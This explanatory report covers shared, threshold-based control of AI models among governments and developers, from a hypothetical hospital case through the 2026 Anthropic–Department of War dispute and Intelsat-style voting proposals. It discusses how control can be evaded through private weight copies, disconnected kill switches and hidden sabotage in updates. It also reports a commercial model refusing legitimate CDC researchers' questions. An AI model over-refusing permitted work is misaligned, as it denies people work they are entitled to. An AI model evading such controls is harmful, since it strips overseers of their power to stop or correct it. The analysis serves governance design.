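# Shared and time-limited control of AI systems among several developers or governments

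## What it means to share control of an AI system

When several developers or governments share control of an AI system, they all use it and each has some authority over it, but none can direct it alone. Each is a party to the arrangement. Banks apply the same principle when they require two signatures on a large cheque. The principle is harder to apply to an AI system than to a bank account, because the valuable part of the system is a set of computer files, which anyone holding them can copy and which can serve very different purposes.

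In a hypothetical case, governments A, B and C and a developer, D, share a model for 180 days to find and repair software flaws in hospital networks. At least three of the four must agree before anyone runs it. They are cautious because a model that can find flaws to repair can usually find the same flaws for someone who wants to break in. No government wants another to have sole control of such a model, and none wants to depend on D's goodwill.

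Their agreement uses a threshold (k-of-n) rule, under which an action needs the approval of at least k of the n parties, here three of four. Any two parties can block a run by withholding their approval, but no party can do so alone, so none has a veto.

### What there is to control

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers (often many billions) set during training. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the finished weights takes only a storage device and some time, and whoever has a usable copy and enough computers can run the model. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "copy problem" for the general difficulty that once someone shares information, the recipient controls its use, and usually nothing technical prevents the recipient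 from passing it on.

Running a model means loading its weights into processors and computing an output from each input. For a large model, this requires specialised chips, normally in a data centre. A party that holds the weights cannot use them without this hardware, and the hardware's owner can switch the model off regardless of what the other parties have agreed. Ordinary software passes users' requests to the model and returns its answers, and the parties can program this software to reject any request that lacks the necessary approvals.

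D may also update the model, either by training it further, which changes the weights, or by changing its standing instructions or the tools it can use, which does not. Suppose three parties test and approve the model on day 1 and D installs a new version on day 40. Their tests give them very little evidence about the new version, and they may not even know that it is new. Bluemke and colleagues use almost this example to describe what they call the edit problem, in which someone who receives an audited model cannot tell, without special verification, whether anyone has altered it since the audit.

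Different parties may hold these points of control, and the division of votes does not show who holds which. Suppose A, B, C and D have equal votes, but A also owns the data centre and D writes the updates. A can stop the model at any time by cutting the power, and D can turn it into a different model, while B and C can only vote.

Control of an AI system depends on who can replicate it, as well as on who holds the weights and the chips. Bluemke and colleagues use a breakdown by the researcher Irene Solaiman, who separates the model itself from the material that helps outsiders analyse its risks and from the components for replicating it, such as the training code. A party that has the replication components, the data and enough chips can make a similar model of its own, which rules about the shared model won't cover.

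### Six powers and three limits

The word "control" covers at least six powers, which the parties can hand out separately:

- running the model at all;
- instructing it, which here means choosing the hospital and the flaw it works on;
- modifying the weights, the standing instructions or the tools;
- copying the weights to another machine;
- inspecting the model, its test results or the records of what it has done;
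- stopping it.

The three-of-four rule in the hospital case covers only the first. If D keeps a complete copy of the weights on its own servers, it can run the model without asking anybody, so the rule is in effect a promise by D not to do so.

Some of these powers are already separated in practice. Many developers offer their models through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests and get answers without receiving the weights. Outsiders can instruct the model but not copy it, and Bluemke and colleagues point out that the owner can set rules for its use and withdraw access if harmful capabilities are discovered. The separation is not perfect, since users may still try to reverse-engineer a model from its outputs. The closest example they give to a real multi-party case involves only inspection. Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand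 set up a project under the Christchurch Call in which outside researchers were to audit the two companies' recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see, without receiving the systems themselves.

Each power can also have limits. Scope is the set of actions, targets and conditions that a grant of authority covers. For example, a grant might allow a party to repair flaws, but only in hospitals on an agreed list and only where a backup exists. Expiry is the end of authority at a date, usage limit or event that the parties fix in advance, such as the end of day 180. Revocation is the withdrawal of authority before it expires. With expiry, someone must act to renew the authority or it ends, while revocation requires someone to notice a problem, decide to withdraw the authority, and get that decision through to the machines. All three limits depend on preventing private copies,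 because a party with its own copy of the weights and the chips to run it can exceed the agreed scope and keep using the system after its authority ends.

### Two early statements of the idea

Critch and Krueger (2020) named the idea "shareable execution control" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* and listed it among 29 directions for technical research. They use "control" more narrowly than most people do, to mean the stop-gap measures that remain when humans can no longer understand or instruct a system in the normal way, especially shutting it down. They propose granting each stakeholder control over some aspect of the system's execution, so that all of them keep endorsing its operation. They compare this to a hiring committee, which typically rejects a candidate whom one member strongly opposes.

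In one example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology, and in exchange Beta gives Alpha similar control over Beta's. This swap appeals only to an institute that values control over its rival more than its own freedom of action, so it may well not appeal to an institute with a large lead.

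The simplest working version of shared control that Critch and Krueger describe is a program that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. This is easy to build but easy to defeat, since anyone who can get the weights out can run them without the passwords. They also mention cryptographic methods and, for those who distrust purely cryptographic protection, physically separating the parts of a trained system and giving them to different stakeholders.

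They also saw how the scheme could fail by working too well. If stakeholders doubt the system, or disagree about whether it is operating correctly, they may shut down their components so often that it becomes useless and no longer worth sharing. Some arithmetic on the hospital case shows how quickly this bites. Let each of the four parties have the power to stop the model for a day, and let each use it on 5% of days for reasons of its own. The model then stands idle on 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of days, which is 33 of the 180. With one party holding the power it would be nine. (The independence matters: if the same scares alarmed all four at once, the total would stay nearer nine.)

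Critch and Krueger leave open who should be able to order a shutdown. They can imagine requiring full consensus for some systems and letting any stakeholder act alone for others. Their hesitation makes sense, because anyone who can shut down a system can also threaten to do so. Where society depends heavily on a system, they would give shutdown access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable in case of suspected abuse. They add that the danger is a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. On a smaller scale, stopping a model halfway through repairing a hospital's network could also cause harm.

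Three years later, Bluemke and colleagues came to the subject from data privacy, where researchers had spent years on ways to let people use information without possessing it. Their reasons for what they call collective governance of a model are more commercial. Several actors may pool their data, computing or talent and want a say in how the profits are distributed. The public and a for-profit company may want different things from the same model. A firm may even share governance with an outside party to prove that it complies with a law, since the outsider would then know how and when anyone uses the model. Bluemke and colleagues also ask who has the authority to change the arrangement after the parties have settled who may do what, a question that voting rules tend to leave unanswered.

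Both works are proposals, and neither reports a trial of a jointly controlled model. They show that the idea is coherent and that tools exist to implement part of it.

### Why parties would share, and what it costs them

Cost is the most obvious reason to share control of an AI system. Four parties that cannot each afford to train a model may be able to afford one together, and a party that has paid a quarter of the bill will want some control over the model.

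For governments, reassurance is probably the more important reason to share control. Critch and Krueger argue that when a powerful technology is hard to share, anyone who wants a say in its first use is under pressure to build it first, and that systems built for several controllers would relieve some of that pressure. Their argument is based on incentives and seems right, but the relief depends on each party believing that the others have no secret second system.

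The parties may also fear one another. Critch and Krueger imagine a group that would expose the whole public to some risk to advance its political agenda. A second group with authority over the same system would face the same risk but not share the agenda, so it would have every reason to refuse. In the extreme case, the first group wants to use the system to seize power, and a threshold rule prevents it from using the system on its own. However, three of the four parties in the hospital case can still agree to use the model against the fourth, or against somebody outside the arrangement. Critch and Krueger list such collusion as a pitfall, and they note that sharing control between companies may conflict with antitrust law.

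Shared control also has drawbacks, and delay is the most certain. If an attacker is already using a flaw in a hospital's network, every hour the parties spend collecting a third approval gives the attacker more time. Under the three-of-four rule, two parties can block a decision indefinitely by refusing to approve it. Sharing control can also blur responsibility, since each party may assume that another is watching for a danger that worries them all.

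Leakage is the drawback that people outside computer security are most likely to overlook. Suppose that each site with a complete copy of the weights has a 2% chance of losing it to a thief during the 180 days. If all four parties insist on a complete copy, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, and a successful thief could use the system without anyone's approval. Dividing the weights so that no site has a usable copy would change this calculation. Inspectors also add to the risk. Bluemke and colleagues describe a "recursive oversight problem", in which every overseer becomes one more well-informed party that could misuse what it learns.

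### Common rules for separate systems

When several developers or governments share control of an AI system, one participant's refusal can stop it from running. Much of what politicians and companies called control of AI in 2026 was instead a set of common rules for systems that each developer still controlled by itself. A participant who objects under such rules can complain, publish or leave, but the system keeps running.

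Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission were the first to sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September. The signatories want companies to test their most advanced models before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Although the title uses the word "control", the most anyone could do about someone else's model under this plan is convene states. The text is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China had signed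 by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

A week later, the US administration and several large technology companies reached the White House accord, a voluntary pact. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the accord's four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December officials and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January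 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have planned a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays an account from The Information, which Stan had not independently verified. According to that account, the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, and to model it on the one through which US brokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel",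 so the worry about collusion arose before the companies had shared control of anything.

The boundary between shared and sole control is not always sharp. An outside auditor under the accord gets one of the six powers, inspection, over a system that belongs to someone else. If the company needed the auditor's approval before each run, control would be shared. Similarly, a shutdown mechanism that only the developer can use does not share control. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms when they signed President Macron's Paris Call in November, and that the French group CeSIA objected that the text has no means of enforcement.

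### What the four parties have to decide

Governments A, B and C and developer D have so far agreed on two numbers, three-of-four and 180 days. To turn them into a working arrangement they have to settle the following, in roughly this order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. Which of the six powers they share, and which stay with one party.
2. How many of them must agree to each use of a shared power, and whether anyone gets a veto. Three of four may suit running the model and be quite wrong for copying it.
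3. Who gives the daily orders once staff from several countries are working with the model, and what limits each government may place on its own contribution.
4. How to enforce the rule technically, so that two parties who ignore it still cannot run the weights.
5. What the task is: which networks, which repairs, and how much the model may pass on to other people or programs.
6. Whether authority runs out only on day 180, or sooner if the model uses up a fixed amount of computing.
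7. Whether reaching the goal ends the arrangement early, and who certifies that the hospitals' flaws are in fact repaired.
8. How the parties can withdraw authority before any of that happens, and what a departing party still has afterwards, which may include a list of the flaws that nobody has yet repaired.

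## Deciding which powers are shared and which stay with one party

The six powers named earlier (running, instructing, modifying, copying, inspecting and stopping the model) are too broad to put in an agreement. Modifying the model, for example, could mean retraining it or changing one line in a filter, and the parties may want different people to approve each. The parties need to split the six into more specific powers before assigning any of them.

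One way to list the powers is to follow a single request through the system and note every point at which somebody could change what happens or learn about it. Suppose an engineer asks the shared model to look for flaws in a hospital's pharmacy server. Somebody has already decided that this use is permitted. A safety filter, which is separate software that screens requests and answers, may reject the request. The model follows standing instructions that somebody wrote, using weights that somebody trained and may later replace. Other software logs the request and the answer, and somebody can read the log and perhaps delete it. Somebody can also halt the machine partway through.

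For each power, the parties should ask who is able to use it as well as who is allowed to, since the agreement specifies only who is allowed.

The parties can then give each power to one of them, to several jointly, or to nobody. A single holder makes sense where speed or expertise matters and the others would notice misuse. Joint control suits a power that one party could turn against the rest, provided that everyone can wait for the approvals. People tend to overlook the option of giving a power to nobody, which is right for deleting the log, for instance. A written ban won't prevent deletion if whoever runs the machines can still erase files, so the designers have to remove that ability, perhaps by immediately sending each entry to four separate computers, one per party. The drawback of giving a power to nobody is that it also rules out legitimate uses. If nobody can copy the weights,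 for example, nobody can make a backup, and a fire in the data centre would end the project.

Control over safety filters and access to logs are easy to assign badly. A party that can tighten a filter alone can make the model refuse everything, which gives it a veto under any voting rule. Most people worry more about someone loosening a filter. Access to logs is also riskier than it sounds, because the logs of a model that finds flaws include unrepaired ones that an attacker could exploit.

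### How the place of deployment changes control

The same contract can leave a developer with a great deal of control or almost none, depending on whose computers run the model.

If the model runs on D's own computers and the governments use it through an API, D sees every request and can enforce its terms of use by itself. The governments' votes take effect only if D's software counts them.

A customer may instead run the model in its own cloud, on computers that it rents from a cloud company. Depending on the set-up, D might keep a channel for monitoring or have no access at all. The customer can usually decide whether to install a new version. The cloud company can also switch off the machines, although the parties may not have thought to include the company on their list.

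Some military and intelligence networks have no connection to the outside. Once D delivers the model's files to such a network, it cannot read a prompt, adjust a filter or stop a run. It keeps only the ability to make the next version and whatever influence it built into this one. If D trained the model to refuse a task, the model will keep refusing, because the refusal is in the weights. A customer with usable weights and enough skill could try to train the refusal away. The customer can also test the model before accepting it, but will find only the behavior it thinks to test for.

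Court evidence shows that Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov, the version of its general-purpose model for national-security users, than over the commercial version. The commercial version has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene. Anthropic does not see the prompts and cannot read the scores. It has a usage policy for this work but no technical means of enforcing it, so its power over permitted uses amounts to a right to complain if it somehow learns of a breach.

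### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after failing to agree on who should decide what Claude could do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

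That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

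On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If the company did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

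The formal designations came on 3 March, under two statutes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, explained the department's reasoning in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that it might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

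Michael's "operational veto" combined several powers, and the evidence for them varies considerably. One is the power to switch Claude off remotely. Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a sworn declaration that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence against this. Michael's next declaration, a week after the 17 March one, discussed only the risk from updates. Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

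He also said that Anthropic wanted to approve individual operations. He based this on a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Even so, requiring a call is a bad idea. Anthropic presumably meant it as flexibility, since a flat ban has no exceptions, but a commander can't plan around a permission the company might not give when he calls, as he could around a flat ban.

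The remaining power, shaping the model through training and future versions, is one that Anthropic certainly had, as every developer does.

### How the courts ruled

Because two statutes were involved, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial management of wartime procurement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

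Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, not at an open argument over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

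On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. The department's case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains restrictions into the model, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm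 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which leans towards Anthropic's side.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the Act as requiring malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's wording indicates a different kind of threat.

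Some of the majority's evidence also looks weaker given where the model was deployed. Steptoe reports that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. The refusal is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave, because Claude Gov has different safeguards. But it does show that a developer's restrictions can unintentionally hinder legitimate work.

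The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the statute she applied is worded differently. But the two rulings disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks.

As of early December 2026, the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act stands, and the department may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. A permanent injunction blocks the other designation (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The D.C. ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November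 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it appears to be still pending. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban he described is much wider than the two restrictions in the court record.

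### The argument for each side

Unlike a company's directors, an elected government answers to voters and courts for its use of force. If every supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, a commander would be working under rules that no legislature had passed, that varied from one piece of software to the next, and that he might not even know. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. An unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. On this view, it hardly matters whether Anthropic's two limits are sensible, because the next supplier's may not be and the public chose neither supplier.

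Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier that states its conditions before the sale deceives nobody, and that the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. A developer also knows where its product fails, and it should be free not to sell the product for killing if it expects it to kill the wrong people. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm becomes a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. If so, a government could treat almost any contract term it dislikes as a threat to national security.

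These principles can coexist as long as the buyer can leave. The government controls its tools by choosing ones whose terms it accepts, and a supplier whose terms it rejects loses the sale. Penalising the supplier's business with everybody else is much harder to defend. Hegseth did this when he banned all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban. But the supplier's position weakens as the buyer comes to depend on the product. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. A condition that was fair at signing is harder to live with when the buyer has no time to find a replacement. The limits should therefore be final before delivery, and the supplier should not add new ones during an operation.

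### What joint control would have settled

If Anthropic and the department had held the disputed powers jointly, so that neither could install a new version alone, much of the fear of tampering would have gone away. The department was already close to this arrangement, since it and the cloud companies tested every new Claude model before approving it for use.

A shared log would also have helped. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation when speaking to one of the department's software vendors. Michael cited this as evidence of a hostile attitude, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection. A reviewer trusted by both sides could have checked the log and settled the matter privately. The parties could also have replaced the phone call with a procedure specifying who answers, how quickly, and what happens if nobody does.

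Joint control would not have settled what Claude should be used for. If two parties must both agree, each has a veto, and Hegseth had refused to give a vendor one. A third party could break ties, but the department would probably not have let an outsider decide how it fights.

Joint approval of updates also has a limit, because approving a new version doesn't show a party what is in it. The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might deliver a model with hidden sabotage. Only better tests can address this worry, which applies to every developer.

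The dispute also points to a power that the parties could easily leave off their list, which is one party's ability to punish another. The department was Anthropic's customer, but it also belonged to a government that could damage the company's other business. Suppose D has its headquarters in A's territory. If A can threaten D over its votes, A in effect has two of the four votes. It can then block any run, and it needs only one more government's vote to approve one. A could promise in the agreement not to retaliate against D for its votes, but B and C would have to decide how much to trust that promise.

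### The powers in the hospital case

The assignments below assume that the model runs in a single data centre, and that D's engineers can work on it there but D has no remote connection to the site. The thresholds are provisional because the choice of voting rule needs a separate argument.

| Power | Who holds it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Three of the four | This is the rule they have already agreed, and work can continue if one party is absent or obstructive. |
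| Choosing the hospital and the flaw | The government responsible for that hospital | It knows the network and has to answer to patients if a repair goes wrong. |
| Changing the list of permitted uses | All four | Each party joined on the strength of this list, so the others should not be able to widen it. |
| Granting one-off exceptions to the list | Nobody | Exceptions on request would turn a fixed rule into somebody's discretion. |
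| Preparing a new version | D | D has the expertise, and its work has no effect until the others accept it. |
| Installing a new version, standing instructions or tools | Three of the four, after testing | An untested change could replace the model they approved with a different one. |
| Changing the safety filter, in either direction | Three of the four | Loosening it adds danger, and a party that could tighten it alone would have a veto. |
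| Copying the weights | Nobody, including D | One private copy would let its holder ignore every other row, which is worse than having no backup. |
| Reading the log of the model's actions | Each party alone | Each can check the others without asking their permission. |
| Reading details of unrepaired flaws | The government responsible for that hospital | Every additional reader is another possible source for an attacker. |
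| Editing or deleting the log | Nobody | Whoever could do it would be able to hide a breach. |
| Inspecting and testing the model | Each party alone, on dummy networks | A party that needs permission to inspect cannot check those who give it. |
| Emergency stop | Any one party, with three of the four needed to restart | A vote would take too long, and the restart rule keeps one party from idling the model for good. |
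| Operating the data centre | A contractor that answers to all four | The operator can always cut the power, so it should not also have a vote. |
| Changing these assignments | All four | Otherwise three parties could vote away the fourth's protections. |

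## Votes, vetoes and thresholds in joint AI projects

In the hospital case, each party has one vote, and starting a run takes three. Equal votes suit parties that contribute about equally. If A paid for half the computing and C sent only a few engineers, A would probably want more than a quarter of the votes and might stay out without them. A common solution is to weight votes by how much each party has invested or how much it uses the system.

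A party's share of the votes can differ a great deal from its power over decisions. Suppose four parties divide 100 votes by investment, so that A has 52, B 20, C 18 and D 10. Under a simple majority, A decides everything alone, and the other three cannot pass or block anything even if they combine their 48 votes.

A qualified majority is any threshold higher than a simple majority. If the threshold is two-thirds, a proposal needs 67 of the 100 votes, so A needs 15 more than its own. A still has a veto, because the other three can't reach 67 without it, but it can no longer pass a proposal alone. B and C are now equally powerful despite their different shares, since either can reach 67 with A. D has a tenth of the votes but no power, because A and D together have only 62, and any group that reaches 67 with D's votes would also reach it without them.

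A small change in the shares can make a party's votes matter when they didn't before. If C sells four of its votes to B, A and C together have 66, one short of the 67 they need. A then needs either B or both C and D to win, so D's ten votes now matter. A party negotiating its share should therefore list the combinations that can win and count how many need its votes.

The parties also have to decide what happens when a vote fails. Deadlock leaves the model off if starting it requires approval, but leaves it running if stopping it requires approval. A "veto" can therefore mean the power to keep the model off or the power to keep it running.

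### How Intelsat divided its votes

The best-documented precedent for weighted votes over a shared technology is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, through which governments jointly owned the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, traces its history.

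The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, but in 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create one with other countries. The government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. It also wanted to reach developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve, and it needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least permit them.

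In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement to share communications satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1% of the votes. The formula favoured the United States, which had Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, because domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted. New members would reduce the existing members' shares, but they could hold at most 17% in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

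The United States had a permanent veto. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. If the three non-European allies sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it.

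According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have hardly mattered, or members may have settled beforehand because they could predict who would win a vote. COMSAT, which managed the satellites from day to day, was also based in the country with the most votes.

The Europeans had considered building a rival satellite network but lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement, and it expected to lose influence when it did. It thought this was worth accepting in return for speed and control over early choices, such as what kind of satellite to use.

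The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in February 1973. It gave every state one vote in an Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and amendments. A Board of Governors, with about twenty members, ran the system. The governors' votes still depended on use, but none could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If one governor on a board of twenty had a 50% share, the other nineteen would divide the excess ten percentage points and gain about half a point each.

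The board was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a substantive decision could pass with the approval of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

With its votes capped at 40%, the United States could no longer block a decision alone. The other governors' 60% fell short of the two-thirds needed by the weighted route, but any seventeen governors on a board of twenty could overrule it. To block a decision, it therefore needed three other governors to refuse as well. To pass one by the weighted route, it needed at least three other governors who together held roughly 27% of the votes. COMSAT also lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

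The agreement also set out who decided which voting rule applied. Procedural questions needed only a simple majority, with one vote per governor, so a member could gain or lose a great deal depending on whether a question counted as procedural. The chairman decided this, but two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him. Without a provision like this, a majority can avoid a high threshold by declaring that it doesn't apply.

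Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It eventually lost that position to competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, which took the profitable routes. Because Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same service, it could not cut prices in rich countries without also cutting them in poor ones. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

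Intelsat is an encouraging political precedent for sharing AI, because a country with a large lead accepted limits on its own votes and the agreement took only two years to reach. It is much less encouraging about enforcement. A member of a joint AI project could copy a model's weights and run the model privately, but no Intelsat member could copy a satellite in orbit and use it to run a private network.

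### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat's rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It is still unusually useful because it gives numbers, which most proposals on this scale do not.

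Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important, since TSMC makes chips there that no other company can currently replace, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members later.

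Members would put money into the project and receive equity, which would determine their votes and their share of any profit. The United States would get 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes.

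Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and which aims to train into it. MacAskill wants those aims to include a guarantee that the model won't be loyal to any one country or person.

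The requirement for six founders is the most important protection in the plan, but MacAskill's own draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% of the equity. If the rule means two-thirds of the votes that countries can cast, the United States has 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and can make every major decision by itself. If it means two-thirds of all the equity, and the countries with the reserved 10% don't vote, the founders have 67% between them and need 66.7%. Practically every founder would then have a veto, even one with less than 2% of the equity, so New Zealand could block a deployment.

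The plan also needs somebody to determine whether a decision counts as major. MacAskill lists the major decisions but, unlike the Intelsat agreement, names nobody to settle disputes about the list. If a simple majority settled them, the United States could classify a new version of the model as routine maintenance and install it alone.

MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. The founders would each hold an encrypted part of the weights, and six of them would have to cooperate to unlock the model, if this proves technically feasible. Half of the computing would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. MacAskill includes the switches and the divided weights because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once the project had built AGI.

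These measures distribute power differently from the voting shares. The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of nine parts of the weights. New Zealand might have 2% of the votes, yet its prime minister could turn off a data centre in Texas, though someone there could disconnect the switch. If each of the nine founders could stop the whole system and independently did so on 5% of days, it would be idle on 37% of days. The founders would need a rule for restarting it, as the hospital parties have.

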